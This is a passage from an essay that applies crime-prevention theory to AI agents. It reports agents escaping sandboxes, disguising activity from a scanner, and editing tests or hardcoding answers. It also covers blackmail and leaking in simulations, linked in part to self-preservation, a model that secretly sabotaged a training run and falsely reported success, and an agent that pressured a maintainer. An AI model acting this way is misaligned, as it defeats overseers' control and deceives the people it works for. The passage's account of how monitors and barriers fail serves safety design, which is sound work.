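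American figures also suggest a large effect. *The great American car crime decline* (Farrell, 2025) reports that theft of vehicles with immobilisers fell 80 percent relative to a matched control group. American legislation had encouraged manufacturers to improve the security of high-risk vehicles, so the American and Dutch figures need not match.

The barrier weakened about ten years after its introduction, when thieves learned to reprogram a car's electronics and start the engine without the original key. This took preparation and technical knowledge at first, but sellers later turned that knowledge into a product. Autocar's *New keyless car theft law 'won't stop the criminals'* reports that in 2023 a website was offering devices for £2,500 to £30,000 that could take control of several expensive makes of car. Britain has since tried to control such tools by passing a law against keyless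 theft, under which offenders can go to prison.

### Isolation, permissions and tools

AI developers can use all three effort techniques. They can harden the target by running the agent in a sandbox, isolated from the systems it might damage. They can control access by narrowing the agent's permissions, for instance by letting it read a customer database but not change it. They can control tools by withholding any browser, password or access key that the task does not need. Unlike many restrictions, withholding an unnecessary tool does not hinder permitted work, so it does not reduce V, the value of the best permitted option.

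A barrier helps only if it is in place. *Deviant Machines* (Lemieux and Abouzeid, 2026) compares criminological theories with records of AI incidents and recommends that developers verify an agent's isolation. Its cases include four incidents during tests of Anthropic's Claude models, in which the model was told it had no internet access but a configuration error had left the connection open. Each incident involved a single agent working for roughly 10 to 34 hours. In the most serious one, the agent failed several times to register an account it needed, kept trying until it succeeded, and then published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed. Each failure might have led a casual human offender to give up.

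A working barrier can also protect the wrong thing. In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, Ozer and Nti (2026) gave AI agents 20 small programming tasks. Each task had a written specification and five tests, one of which contradicted the specification, so no honest solution could follow the specification and pass all five. The instructions told the agent to follow the specification and leave the test file alone, but also said that the task would count as complete only when every test passed.

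Five of the seven models cheated, in 467 of their 600 attempts. Agents edited the test file in 27 of those cases. In the rest, they wrote their programs to give the answer the faulty test expected. Locking the test file would therefore have blocked the method used in about 6 percent of the cheating. Ozer and Nti suggest also checking the work against hidden tests based on the specification, but did not try this.

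### Barriers that stop and barriers that slow

A barrier that makes the action impossible reduces p, the chance of success in the formula, to zero. An agent with no network connection cannot upload a file however much it would gain, so the threshold of goal conflict is irrelevant. The agent might still try if it wrongly believed it could succeed, but it would fail.

A barrier that only slows the agent raises the effort, e, so whether it holds depends on the threshold. In the original example, where effort was 2 and the threshold was a gain of 8, a barrier that adds 3 units of effort raises the threshold to 14. Suppose an agent has the same chance of success as the person but finds every task a tenth as burdensome. The same barrier then raises its threshold only from 4.4 to 5.

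Effort also limits how many times someone tries. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability s, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − s)ⁿ.

| Attempts | s = 0 | s = 1% | s = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 1% | 5% |
| 10 | 0% | 10% | 40% |
| 60 | 0% | 45% | 95% |
| 300 | 0% | 95% | over 99.9% |

A barrier that fails once in a hundred attempts protects very well against people who try once and give up, but poorly against an agent that tries 300 times. Real attempts are not independent, since an agent may repeat the same mistake or learn from it. The table is therefore only a rough guide, although its column of zeros holds whether or not attempts are independent.

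It is hard to tell whether s is zero or just small. Immobilisers seemed almost impossible to defeat for years, until thieves found a way. A sandbox that has contained one generation of models may likewise have a weakness that those models could not find.

Requiring a person's approval does not reduce s to zero either. Lemieux and Abouzeid describe tests in which the UK's AI Security Institute deliberately gave agents internet access. In one run, an agent invented several identities to persuade a maintainer of a real software project to accept malicious code. A maintainer's refusal helped to prevent harm, but the agent had treated the need for human approval as another obstacle to overcome.

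### A model that kept trying

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model that could work on one problem for very long periods. In one evaluation, the model worked on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, and found an improvement. Its instructions were to post results only to Slack, a workplace messaging service. The model instead followed the contest's instructions, which were to post results on GitHub, a site where programmers share code.

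The sandbox was meant to block outside access. When it blocked earlier models from posting to GitHub, they gave up. The new model spent about an hour looking for a weakness in the sandbox, found one and posted its result.

The model had already made its discovery and was allowed to report it on Slack, so little depended on whether it could also post the result elsewhere. The goal conflict was tiny by human standards, and most people would have just used Slack. The sandbox had been enough to stop models that gave up, but requiring more effort does not deter a model that keeps trying.

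OpenAI emphasises the new model's persistence, but the model may also have been better at finding weaknesses. Greater skill would raise p, while persistence would mean a low e or more attempts, and one episode is not enough to tell these effects apart. OpenAI also chose to publish this case, so it is weak evidence of how often such episodes happen.

In another task, the same model tried to recover other systems' private solutions. An automatic scanner blocked its first attempt, so the model disguised what the scanner was looking for. It told the user, and wrote in its reasoning, that it was doing this to get round the scanner. The block showed that someone did not want this done, but the model treated it as a technical problem to solve.

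### What an agent loses when someone catches it

Research on deterrence distinguishes the certainty of punishment from its severity. *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016), the US National Institute of Justice's summary of a 2013 essay by the criminologist Daniel Nagin, describes the certainty of being caught as "a vastly more powerful deterrent than the punishment". In a later chapter, *Deterrence*, Nagin clarifies that he means the certainty of apprehension, not the severity of what follows. In the simple formula, doubling the chance of being caught (q) has the same effect as doubling the loss (L), but people evidently respond more to the chance of being caught.

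It is unclear what L stands for when the offender is an AI agent, since the agent pays no fine and serves no prison term. Lemieux and Abouzeid point out that the consequences fall on the developer, its partners and the victim. Classical deterrence requires an offender to anticipate a penalty, and they found no equivalent in the incidents they studied.

The expected loss qL does have a clear meaning when detection lowers the agent's score in training. But some penalties train a model to hide the behaviour, so a penalty has to make the behaviour rarer, not just harder to detect.

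When detection ends the task, the loss from detection, L, is the expected gain from the workaround. Suppose a monitor stops the run with probability q before the workaround can succeed. The expected gain falls from pG to (1 − q)pG, so L is pG. In the original example this is 0.5 times 10, or 5, the same value of L used there.

Stopping a run can take away only the credit the agent would otherwise have earned, so an agent with no permitted way to earn credit has little to lose. Unless it is certain to be caught, its only reasons not to try breaking the rule are the effort involved and the weight it gives the rule. The monitor deters more if the agent also loses credit for permitted work when it is caught, as in the earlier example.

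Telling an agent that someone is watching takes much less work than building a monitor. In half of their original 600 runs, Ozer and Nti told the agents that a human auditor would review every file change afterwards. The notice seemed to reduce cheating, but the effect was not statistically significant after a correction for testing several hypotheses. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in 97 percent of runs without the notice and 75 percent with it. DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3.7-Plus hardly changed, and two Claude models never cheated.

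Ozer and Nti then added two models outside their original plan. The notice cut cheating by Kimi K3 from 57 of 60 runs to 26 of 60, but Gemini 3.6 Flash cheated every time with or without it. In total, the notice clearly affected two of the five models that cheated. Another experiment, *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?* (2026), placed AI agents in teams. Telling some of them that an auditor was reading their chat did not quiet them.

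These results may be weak partly because the notice raised the agent's estimate of q but attached no penalty to being caught, so L may have stayed near zero. In cheating runs, DeepSeek and Qwen thought about detection much more often when they had seen the notice. Some agents also seem to have expected the auditor's approval. One Qwen agent edited a faulty test despite the ban and reasoned that a human auditor should understand why the fix was necessary. This was easier to believe because the instructions did not state whether the specification or the tests took priority. Ozer and Nti conclude that developers may need to build supervision into the environment instead of stating it in the instructions, though they did not test this.

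### Delay and the chance to step in

A monitor that can stop an agent in time works even if the agent does not care about being caught. If a barrier holds for D minutes, an alarm goes off after A minutes, and the response takes another R minutes, the response comes in time when A + R is less than D. The barrier then helps even if the agent would certainly have got through eventually.

After the incidents with its long-running model, OpenAI paused internal access and built a monitor that tracks actions across a whole session. Each action in a workaround can look acceptable on its own, so checking actions one at a time may miss the workaround. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who decides whether to let the model continue. An automatic pause makes R very short, but false alarms interrupt permitted work and so reduce V.

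OpenAI tested the new safeguards by replaying a small set of tasks in which the model had misbehaved before. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low severity. The test is rough because a model may not repeat the same actions in a replay, and OpenAI published no detection rates. OpenAI also restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention in the several weeks that followed.

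The alarm has to come sooner when people have to respond to it. Lemieux and Abouzeid report that OpenAI now requires its responders to pause any activity they cannot clear within 30 minutes. If a sandbox holds for an hour, as it did against the long-running model, the alarm has to reach them within the first half hour. It also has to reach someone who will act on it. During the July 2026 attack, Hugging Face's security software detected the signs but did not rate them serious enough to alert the staff on call.

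Responding after a workaround has succeeded may not undo it. OpenAI quickly closed the submission that its model had posted to GitHub, but other contestants had already seen the method, and six successive record-setting entries later cited it.

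## Reducing the reward

Benefit denial leaves an offence possible but removes its reward. *Reducing the rewards of shoplifting* (DiLonardo and Clarke, 1996) illustrates this with the clothes hangers in many hotels, which have no hook and fit only the loops on the hotel's rail. A guest can still steal one, but it is useless at home.

In the formula for workarounds, a barrier lowers the chance of success, p, or raises the effort, e, while benefit denial lowers the gain, G. This difference matters more as agents improve, because greater ability pushes p towards 1 and e towards zero but does not change G. If G is no larger than V, the value of the best permitted option, then pG cannot exceed V, however skilled the agent is. The workaround is not worth trying, even if the agent is unmonitored and gives the rule no weight.

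### Clean trains in New York

By 1984, graffiti covered every car in the New York subway. Graffiti writers wanted to "get up", which meant having people all over the city see their names. Police knew who the 500 or so writers were, but overloaded juvenile courts released those the police arrested. Writers cut through the fences around the train yards. When the city made offenders clean trains as a punishment, they learned how to make their graffiti last longer.

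*Subway Graffiti in New York City* (Sloan-Howitt and Kelling, 1990) describes the programme that ended graffiti on the city's subway trains. In May 1984 the Transit Authority chose two trains and put cleaning crews at the ends of their lines. If the crews could not remove new graffiti from a car within two hours, the Authority took the car out of service. It kept to this rule even in the rush hour, when it withdrew cars at least ten times in five years. It added more cars to the programme each year and withdrew the last graffiti-covered car for cleaning on 12 May 1989. By then the number of cleaners had risen from 691 to 1,622.

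The best clue to why this worked comes from yards that held both clean cars and cars still awaiting the programme. Graffiti writers who broke in painted the cars that were already marked and left the clean ones alone. Once they were past the fence, either kind of car took about the same effort to paint. Painting a clean car was slightly riskier, though, because the police put more effort into pursuing people who did.

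A failure from the year before also suggests that rapid removal mattered, since clean paint attracted vandals when their graffiti would stay on it. According to Second Avenue Sagas' *For the MTA, a graffiti-free 25 years* (2014), the Authority painted hundreds of cars bright white in 1983, and vandals readily painted graffiti on them.

Sloan-Howitt and Kelling had no comparison group, and the Authority made many other changes at the same time. Police rode the first clean trains full time, officers worked undercover as cleaners, and staff mended damaged fences within 24 hours. Arrests for graffiti and vandalism fell from 2,918 in 1984 to 1,088 in 1988, which fits a fall in offending, but the Authority had also stopped measuring its success by arrests. The programme as a whole clearly worked, but it is less certain how much of its success was due to the lost reward.

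### Ink tags and disabled phones

An ink tag is a small plastic device that stains a garment if a thief tries to force it off. Cashiers remove it with a special tool. DiLonardo and Clarke evaluated the tags in an American chain of more than 1,000 women's clothing stores. They measured shortage, the value of stock that should have been in a store but was missing. Shortage includes losses from shoplifting, employee theft and clerical errors.

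Fourteen new stores that opened with ink tags had shortages of 1.49 percent of sales, compared with 1.74 percent for the whole chain. The difference is modest, and new stores may lose less stock anyway. A more informative test came from four stores that had high losses despite electronic tags, which sound an alarm at the door. A year after the chain replaced the electronic tags with ink tags, annual shortages in these stores had fallen by 42 percent, from $191,500 to $111,600, and from 4.5 to 2.4 percent of sales. Ink tags, which spoil the reward, apparently worked better there than electronic tags, which raise the risk of being caught.

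However, four stores is a small sample, and stores with unusually high losses often improve without help. The chain had also begun counting the tags every week, which may have made staff more careful. *A systematic review of tagging as a method to reduce theft* (Sidebottom, Thornton and colleagues, 2017) found eight studies of the effect of shop tags, but no other study of ink tags. After five years, DiLonardo and Clarke saw signs that the tags were working slightly less well, possibly because thieves had learned to defeat them.

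The evidence on remotely disabling stolen phones is weaker still. A three-city coalition credited these "kill switches" with a fall in theft between January 2013 and December 2014, when iPhone crime fell 40 percent in San Francisco and iPhone robberies fell 25 percent in New York (The Register, 2015). These are simple before-and-after figures, and Commsrisk reports that crime fell in some cities after Apple introduced its switch but not in others. On the reward itself, the Home Office's *Reducing Mobile Phone Theft and Improving Security* (2014) cites police intelligence that the black-market value of iPhones in London dropped, although it attributes the drop to the greater risk of handling a stolen phone.

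### Where a workaround pays an AI agent

A workaround can reward an AI agent both in training and in use. In training, the reward is a high score, which strengthens the behaviour. In use, there is usually no score, and the reward is completing the task. A better grader does not remove this second reward, because an agent that gets past a sandbox to post its result on a website, for example, has still completed the task.

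A developer can reduce a workaround's payoff in use by rejecting what it produces. A company's software might accept an agent's work only through an approved channel and cancel any access the agent obtained without permission. This resembles the two-hour rule on the subway and depends just as much on speed.

In training, most developers rely on a method that *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) calls patching. When they notice a bad behaviour, they change the reward so that the behaviour no longer earns any. A grader can also check how the agent reached its result and, for example, reject a correct answer that the agent copied. The agent can still copy the answer, but it gets no reward for it. Both remedies fail when the grader cannot recognise the bad behaviour. Farquhar and colleagues warn that training against a weak monitor may leave only behaviour that the monitor misses, much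 as weak antibiotics leave resistant bacteria.

Developers can also remove exploitable tasks from training. How many they need to remove depends on the agent. Suppose that a share f of the tasks reward a workaround with G and offer nothing for permitted work, and that the agent cannot tell these tasks from sound ones. It tries the workaround on every task and does the permitted work if the attempt fails. Leaving penalties aside, this strategy pays on average when

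f × pG > e

With the original numbers, where p is 0.5, G is 10 and e is 2, more than 40 percent of the tasks would have to be exploitable. For the more capable agent, with p at 0.9 and e at 0.2, just over 2 percent would be enough. An agent that could recognise the exploitable tasks would spend no effort on the others, so even a few could strengthen the habit of exploiting them. Removing all such tasks from training, however, would leave the agent with no practice at handling a broken task properly.

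Another option is to limit how much a very high score counts. Suppose permitted work earns 4 and a workaround earns 10, so the goal conflict is 6. If scores are capped at 5, the conflict shrinks to 1. Quantilization, which Taylor proposed in 2015, has a similar purpose. The agent picks at random from the higher-rated part of a range of ordinary actions instead of always taking the top-rated one.

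A cap on the reward helps much less when the task is impossible, because permitted work earns nothing and the conflict is still 5. Tests with a single correct answer already have a cap, since no answer can be better than correct, but agents still look for ways to cheat on them.

### How MONA removes the payoff from a scheme

Some workarounds take several steps, none of which looks wrong alone. Farquhar and colleagues designed MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", to stop training from rewarding these workarounds even when nobody detects them.

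Ordinary reinforcement learning gives each step credit for its own reward and for the rewards that follow. A step that achieves nothing useful can therefore gain strength because it makes a later step pay. MONA handles each step separately:

1. The agent takes a step, such as writing a set of tests for a program.
2. The grader rewards the immediate result.
3. An overseer, who may be a person or an AI model, estimates how useful the step will be for the rest of the task and adds a reward for approval. The overseer does not wait to see how the step turns out.
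4. Training adjusts the behaviour according to the sum of these two rewards and ignores anything the agent earns later.

Suppose an agent writes the tests that will later grade its own program. Easy tests and thorough tests are equally correct, so either set earns a reward of 1. A sloppy program then earns another 1 on the easy tests but only 0.6 on the thorough ones. Ordinary training uses the total reward, which is 2 with easy tests and 1.6 with thorough ones, so it reinforces writing easy tests. MONA uses only the reward for the tests themselves, which is 1 in both cases, so it doesn't favor easy tests. If the overseer adds even 0.1 for thoroughness, MONA reinforces writing thorough tests.

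Farquhar and colleagues set up much the same situation with Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model. After ordinary training, the model wrote correct but trivial tests. Its programs scored well on those tests and badly on better ones the researchers had held back. After training with MONA, its programs scored lower on its own tests but higher on the held-back ones. Both methods used the same rewards, so the difference came from whether later rewards counted towards earlier steps.

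In another experiment, the model rewrote loan applications to leave out the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected each one from the rewritten text alone. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. In the invented data, nationality always predicted the right answer and the applicant's cash flow did so only 70 percent of the time, so the model could score higher by hinting at nationality in the rewritten text. The ordinarily trained model almost never triggered the monitor, but it described an English applicant more negatively than an otherwise identical Welsh one and decided accordingly. The MONA model reached roughly the best score possible without using nationality.

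One run suggests that the penalty did not teach the model to hide what it was doing. The researchers had reversed the penalty by mistake, which rewarded the model for mentioning nationality, but it still conveyed the information through tone. They suspect that the model tended to avoid mentioning nationality from the start. The experiment does show that a monitor can miss a hidden signal that ordinary training rewards.

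A third test used a simple grid in which an agent had to push one block into a hole. A camera ended the run when it detected a block going in. The agent could score twice by first pushing a block in front of the camera, then getting both blocks into the hole. Agents that learned from rewards many steps ahead found this trick, while the MONA agent pushed in one block as intended. When the researchers made the overseer's estimates less accurate, the agent needed to look further ahead to solve the task, but it still avoided the trick when it looked a suitable middle distance ahead.

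MONA depends on keeping actual outcomes out of the overseer's approval. In a variation on the loan experiment, the researchers based approval on what happened when a fixed copy of a model finished the task. The hidden signal returned, because a step could again earn reward for the good outcome it had set up.

The main drawback of MONA is that the agent cannot easily learn a good strategy that its overseer does not understand. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move that looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. MONA would probably not have reinforced such a move. Farquhar and colleagues therefore advised against using the method on the systems of early 2025, whose failures they expected developers to catch by other means. The Hugging Face attack came 18 months later, so the method's benefits may now outweigh this drawback, but nobody can settle that from experiments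 with one older language model and two-step tasks.

MONA also does not prevent cheating that fits inside a single step. For example, after writing its tests, an agent can write a program that only prints the expected answers. Most of the cheating that Ozer and Nti observed was this kind. Developers can shorten the steps so that the overseer can judge each one, but the overseer still has to recognise the cheating.

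### Whether more training closes the gap

MONA gives up some of the score that ordinary training could reach. Whether this is a real loss depends on what the extra score represents. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, studied this with a text version of the AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of small puzzles from 2017. In some of the puzzles, the agent receives one score while a hidden score measures what the researchers want.

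Boat Race is a grid version of the boat game mentioned earlier. The agent is supposed to complete laps and earns points for crossing arrow tiles in the right direction, but it can also earn points by stepping on and off a single tile. In Absent Supervisor, the agent loses points for taking a shortcut only when a supervisor is present, while the hidden score deducts points every time.

Çağatan and Zhao trained four versions of the Qwen2.5 language model, ranging from 1.5 billion to 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Before training, all four did badly on both scores, with no gap like the one that appeared later. The table gives approximate results for the two larger models.

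| Puzzle | Parameters | Score the agent received | Hidden score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absent Supervisor | 7 billion (two of three runs) | 25 | 10 |
| Absent Supervisor | 14 billion | 40 | 25 |
| Boat Race | 7 billion and 14 billion | 22 | 0 |

Training therefore opened a gap between the score and the intended result. Çağatan and Zhao describe the gap in Absent Supervisor as narrower for the largest model, but in these rounded figures it is about 15 points for both sizes. The hidden score improved with size, so some of the larger model's extra points reflected real improvement. The largest model's runs on these two puzzles also stopped before training had settled, and longer training might change the result.

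Prompts that encouraged exploration, a longer memory of past moves and finer credit for individual steps all failed to close the gap. The failure of finer credit is relevant to MONA, because the Boat Race trick earns points as soon as the agent steps on the tile. Ignoring later rewards would therefore not remove the incentive. An overseer would have to disapprove of the trick strongly enough to cancel the points.

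When the score matched what the researchers wanted, training mostly helped. In a puzzle whose hazards moved between training and testing, all the models improved on both layouts. In another puzzle, the agent had to cross an island safely, but most of the models learned to walk into the water, because each move lost the agent a point and drowning ended the run sooner than wandering about. One run of the largest model reached the goal reliably, but other runs did not. An accurate score is therefore a better basis for further training than a flawed one, though it does not guarantee that the agent will find the right behaviour.

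Some of what looks like cheating in these puzzles may be a misunderstanding, since the prompts did not state the goal. Çağatan and Zhao told a much larger model, without any extra training, that the goal was to complete laps, and its hidden score in Boat Race rose from −9 to 22. Another model of the same size, which reasons at length before acting, reached 48 without being told. Stating the goal is easy and can help a great deal, but it did not raise the first model's score to the level of the second.

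### A reward the agent still expects

Graffiti writers gave up on clean subway cars only gradually, as they realised that nobody would see their work. Until then, they risked arrest for a reward that no longer existed. The agents that attacked Hugging Face made a similar mistake, working for days to improve a score that the attack could not raise. But an agent's own score may not have been the only attraction. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) reports that other agents apparently persuaded one of the attackers to try an experiment that would make it fail individually.

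Shops have reason to make their tags easy to notice. Sidebottom and colleagues describe an American clothing retailer that replaced bulky alarm tags with less visible ones in 355 stores. Losses in those stores rose by 251 percent, compared with 33 percent in the control stores. Staff blamed the lack of a visible deterrent, though they also thought the new tags were easier to remove. Alarm tags work mainly by raising the thief's risk of being caught, but a hidden ink tag would have the same weakness. It might ruin a stolen coat without persuading the thief to leave it in the shop, which is why manufacturers print a warning on the tag.

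An AI agent can learn in training that a workaround is no longer rewarded, but this takes repeated attempts, so a developer who fixes a grader late in training may leave much of the habit intact. Once deployed, an agent typically starts each run with only what it learned in training and what is in its instructions. If the developer has since made a workaround worthless, the developer needs to state this in the instructions.

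Such a notice may not be enough, because the agent has to believe it, and a detailed description of a check also helps an agent trying to defeat that check. The agents that attacked Hugging Face expected the grader to check their methods, and they responded by studying the grader. A shopper who reads the warning on an ink tag can pay for the coat or leave without it, but an agent has no comparable choice if its task is impossible and it has no approved way to stop.

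## Removing provocations

Richard Wortley, the criminologist who objected that settings can create a motive as well as an opportunity, studied both prisons and pubs. He noticed that crowding, discomfort and rude treatment led to violence in each. Prisoners, unlike shoppers, cannot leave when they dislike the crowd or how they are treated. A man who goes into a pub for a quiet drink and ends up in a fight did not go there intending to fight.

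### How a setting can supply a motive

Wortley (2001), in *Classification of Techniques for Controlling Situational Precipitators of Crime*, argued that two separate things influence a potential offender: the perceived drawbacks and benefits of a crime, and features of the setting that lead people to commit crimes they would not otherwise have considered. Clarke's techniques dealt mainly with the first.

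Wortley called these features precipitators and divided them into four kinds. Prompts bring an act to mind, as an open window does for a burglar. Pressures come from other people, such as friends who steal or a boss who wants the accounts falsified. Permissions make a forbidden act seem acceptable, for example because everyone else takes bribes. Provocations, in his narrow sense, cause stress or anger, as when equipment fails, a room is overcrowded or noise is constant.

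In Wortley's model, precipitators act before a person weighs costs and benefits. If the setting never produces a wish to offend, nobody tries to get past the controls. If it does, the person then considers the effort, risk and reward. Locks and guards can therefore backfire, because a conspicuous barrier or an overbearing notice may frustrate people and strengthen their motive to offend. Wortley also warned that a prison that concentrates on removing irritations may have too little control over what prisoners do.

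### Cornish and Clarke's reply

Cornish and Clarke (2003), in *Opportunities, Precipitators and Criminal Decisions*, agreed that such features matter, but less often than Wortley suggested. Most situational techniques had been designed with a predatory offender in mind, who arrives ready to commit the crime and uses the setting only to judge effort, risk and reward. Wortley's account depends on a provoked offender, who arrives without that intention. Cornish and Clarke doubted that a setting often creates a motive from nothing. A therapist may let an aggressive remark pass, while a young man whose standing depends on answering it starts a fight, because the remark touches a concern he already had.

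They listed five conditions under which provocations and pressures have the most influence:

- They threaten someone's life or safety.
- They occur in a "capsule environment" such as a prison, where people have to live and from which they cannot easily escape.
- They threaten something central to a person's way of life.
- They happen repeatedly.
- They are the last straw for someone who already has a motive.

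Elsewhere, most people avoid the irritations of daily life or learn to deal with them. A motivated offender may take an opportunity the first time it appears, but a provocation may have to recur many times before it has any effect.

It can also be hard to tell how a feature of the setting contributes to crime. A rowdy bar may provoke fights, or it may attract people who like fighting. Cornish and Clarke suggested finding out how different kinds of fights start and who starts them. If the regulars come looking for trouble, they may simply stop coming once the bar is calmer.

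Wortley had proposed 16 techniques for controlling precipitators, to be used alongside Clarke's existing 16, but Cornish and Clarke merged the two lists. They put most of the techniques for countering permissions under "removing excuses" and combined many of those for countering prompts, pressures and provocations in the new column, "reduce provocations". In that column, "provocation" means any feature of the setting that creates or strengthens a motive, which is broader than Wortley's use of the word. Cornish and Clarke kept effort, risk and reward as the core of the method because these matter to every offender, including persistent ones.

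### Why a smaller conflict matters more than a stronger barrier

An AI agent's working conditions resemble a capsule environment in several ways. The agent often cannot leave its task, and the same error may recur dozens of times, blocking the one thing it was instructed to achieve. These conditions can matter even if the agent feels nothing like frustration, because they change the relative value of its options.

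In the formula for workarounds, a provocation widens the goal conflict by raising G, the gain from a successful workaround, or by lowering V, the value of the best permitted option. For example, news that a company will replace an agent raises G if blackmail could prevent the replacement and the agent gives weight to preventing it. A permitted tool that always fails lowers V.

Barriers and monitors don't narrow this gap, and they reduce the net value of a workaround less for a more capable agent. In the worked example with a gain of 10, that net value is 1 for the first agent and 6.8 for the more capable one, but closing the gap works for both agents.

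Benefit denial also lowers G, but only once the agent has learned that the reward is gone. Removing a provocation avoids this problem when it prevents the conflict from arising. If the permitted tool works, the agent has no failure to work around, so nobody needs to convince it that a workaround would be pointless.

### Sixteen models in a simulated company

In 2025, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published an experiment that varied the provocations and left the opportunity in place. Each of 16 models played an AI agent that read a fictional company's email and could send messages without human approval. In one story, the emails revealed that an executive was having an affair, which gave the agent material for blackmail. In the other, the agent worked for a military contractor, and a supposed competitor asked it to hand over secret blueprints it had access to.

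The researchers varied whether the agent in these stories faced a threat and whether its goal clashed with the company's. The agent read in emails either that the company would replace it later that day or that it would not. In some versions, the agent's instructions gave it a primary goal, such as serving American interests, while the company was moving towards a "global perspective". In the versions without a clash, the agent had no special goal. The researchers never instructed the agent to blackmail anyone or leak information.

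The table shows how often some of the models misbehaved, as a percentage of 100 runs for each model and version. The last row is the simple average of the published rates for all 16 models.

| Model | Blackmail, with both a threat and a clash of goals | Blackmail, with a threat alone | Leaking blueprints, with a clash of goals alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96 | 86 | 57 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95 | 78 | 100 |
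| GPT-4.1 | 80 | 0 | 99 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79 | 66 | 73 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 65 | 1 | 4 |
| GPT-4o | 15 | 0 | 6 |
| Qwen3-235B | 9 | 0 | 76 |
| Average of all 16 | 62 | 33 | 60 |

With neither a threat nor a clash of goals, no model blackmailed anyone, and the only leak was in one of Llama 4 Maverick's 100 runs. The agents could still read about the affair and send the blueprints, so in this experiment opportunity alone led to almost no harm. In the 1928 study, by contrast, many schoolchildren cheated when they had the chance.

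The last column covers a different offence, so it cannot show whether a threat or a clash of goals has the stronger effect. A fairer comparison is possible for Claude Opus 4, because Anthropic also reported how often it leaked the blueprints when it faced both. It leaked them 96 percent of the time with both, 57 percent with the clash alone and zero percent with neither.

The results also support part of Cornish and Clarke's reply. Faced with the same threat and clash of goals, Llama 4 Maverick never blackmailed the executive, while Claude Opus 4 nearly always did. How much the provocation mattered depended on something each model brought to the setting, presumably from its training. GPT-4.1, for example, did not blackmail anyone over its replacement alone, but it leaked the blueprints almost every time the leak served its assigned goal.

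Reassurance removed only part of the provocation. In the version with only a threat, the emails stated that the new model had the same priorities and performed better. Some models wrote in their reasoning that nobody could verify this, and others assumed that their shutdown must be bad for the company because they had served it well. Anthropic could not tell how much of the blackmail came from a tendency towards self-preservation, from bad reasoning or from suspicion of the story.

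The wording of the assigned goal greatly affected how often Claude Opus 4 leaked documents. Anthropic gave the model eight goals, each opposed to the company's plans, and did not threaten to replace it. The model leaked documents in 2 percent of runs when its goal was to put ethical principles first and in 84 percent when its goal concerned individual autonomy. A company that tells an agent to pursue one aim above all others may therefore create a conflict that a more modest instruction would have avoided.

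Removing both provocations, the threat and the clash of goals, was more effective than direct prohibitions. When Claude Opus 4 was instructed not to use personal affairs as leverage or disclose confidential information, its blackmail rate fell from 96 to 37 percent and its leaking rate from 96 to 75 percent. With both provocations removed and no such instruction, both rates were zero.

These rates are not estimates of how often agents blackmail people in ordinary use, because the researchers repeatedly revised the stories to get misbehaviour from Claude Sonnet 3.6 and Claude Opus 4. They also ruled out honest alternatives by implying that colleagues had already failed to persuade the executive, that the board was out of reach and that his likely successors agreed with him. Anthropic found that models generally preferred an ethical option when they had one. Blocking those options made the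 results easier to measure, but it also made the lack of alternatives part of the provocation.

The models may also have suspected that the stories were invented. In another version, Claude Opus 4 had instructions to decide first whether it was being tested. It blackmailed in 55.1 percent of the runs where it stated that the situation was real and in 6.5 percent of those where it stated that it was being tested. This suggests that suspicion did not cause the misbehaviour and may have reduced it, although a model's written reasoning does not always reflect how it reached its decision.

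### Sabotage in newer models

In a July 2026 follow-up, *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues looked for similar behaviour in newer models, again in simulations. They note that Anthropic has reported substantial progress against the misbehaviour in the original blackmail tests, and their search concentrated on other kinds of failure.

In one scenario, an AI agent works on a research project at an AI company. The team plans to train a model in a way that removes some of its internal representations of introspection. The agent has objected that this would take away the model's ability to withdraw consent. The project lead has overruled the agent, restricted its right to post in the team's discussion, and scheduled the training run for that evening with the safety checks turned off.

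In the clearest transcript, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro reasoned that if it cancelled the run openly, the team would notice and restart it. It secretly arranged for the run to complete without any effect, then reported success. It revealed what it had done only after the project lead asked directly about the run.

Lynch and colleagues ran the scenario 20 times with each of 12 models. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered in 19 runs and hid the interference in 11. Kimi K2.6 hid a minor action in one run, and the other ten models hid nothing in 200 runs. Openly overriding the team was far more common. Ten of the 12 models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, each did so in 5 to 13 runs, for example by pausing the training without permission and telling the team.

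This scenario contains both an assignment the agent objects to and a hard control of the kind Wortley warned about. The project lead restricted the agent's posts, which took away its permitted way to object but left it able to change the training run. The agent's V fell, while its chance of success stayed the same. Every counted run used this scenario, so the counts cannot show whether the restriction provoked the sabotage or the original disagreement was enough to cause it.

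The counts also can't be used to rank the models, because the researchers developed the scenario mainly by testing versions on Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and a different version might have affected other models more. In 12 of its 20 runs, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote that it might be in a test, which it did more often than any other model. It hid its interference in 7 of those 12 runs and in 4 of the other 8, too small a difference to show that its suspicion affected whether it hid the interference.

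At least one agent has reacted badly to an obstacle in the real world. Lynch and colleagues describe how a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a charting library, rejected code that an autonomous agent had submitted. The agent then published an article attacking him personally, to pressure him into changing his mind. Maintainers have to reject poor contributions, so nobody could have removed this provocation entirely. The project or the agent's operator could have given the agent a permitted next step, such as revising the code or appealing to a second maintainer, but one incident isn't enough to tell whether the agent would have taken it.

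### Programming tasks with no honest solution

Agents meet small obstacles, such as a test that their program cannot pass, more often than situations that might lead to blackmail or sabotage. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measures how often agents cheat when they face such a test. Its programming tasks come from two established collections. LiveCodeBench has self-contained problems, and SWE-bench requires changes to real software with many files.

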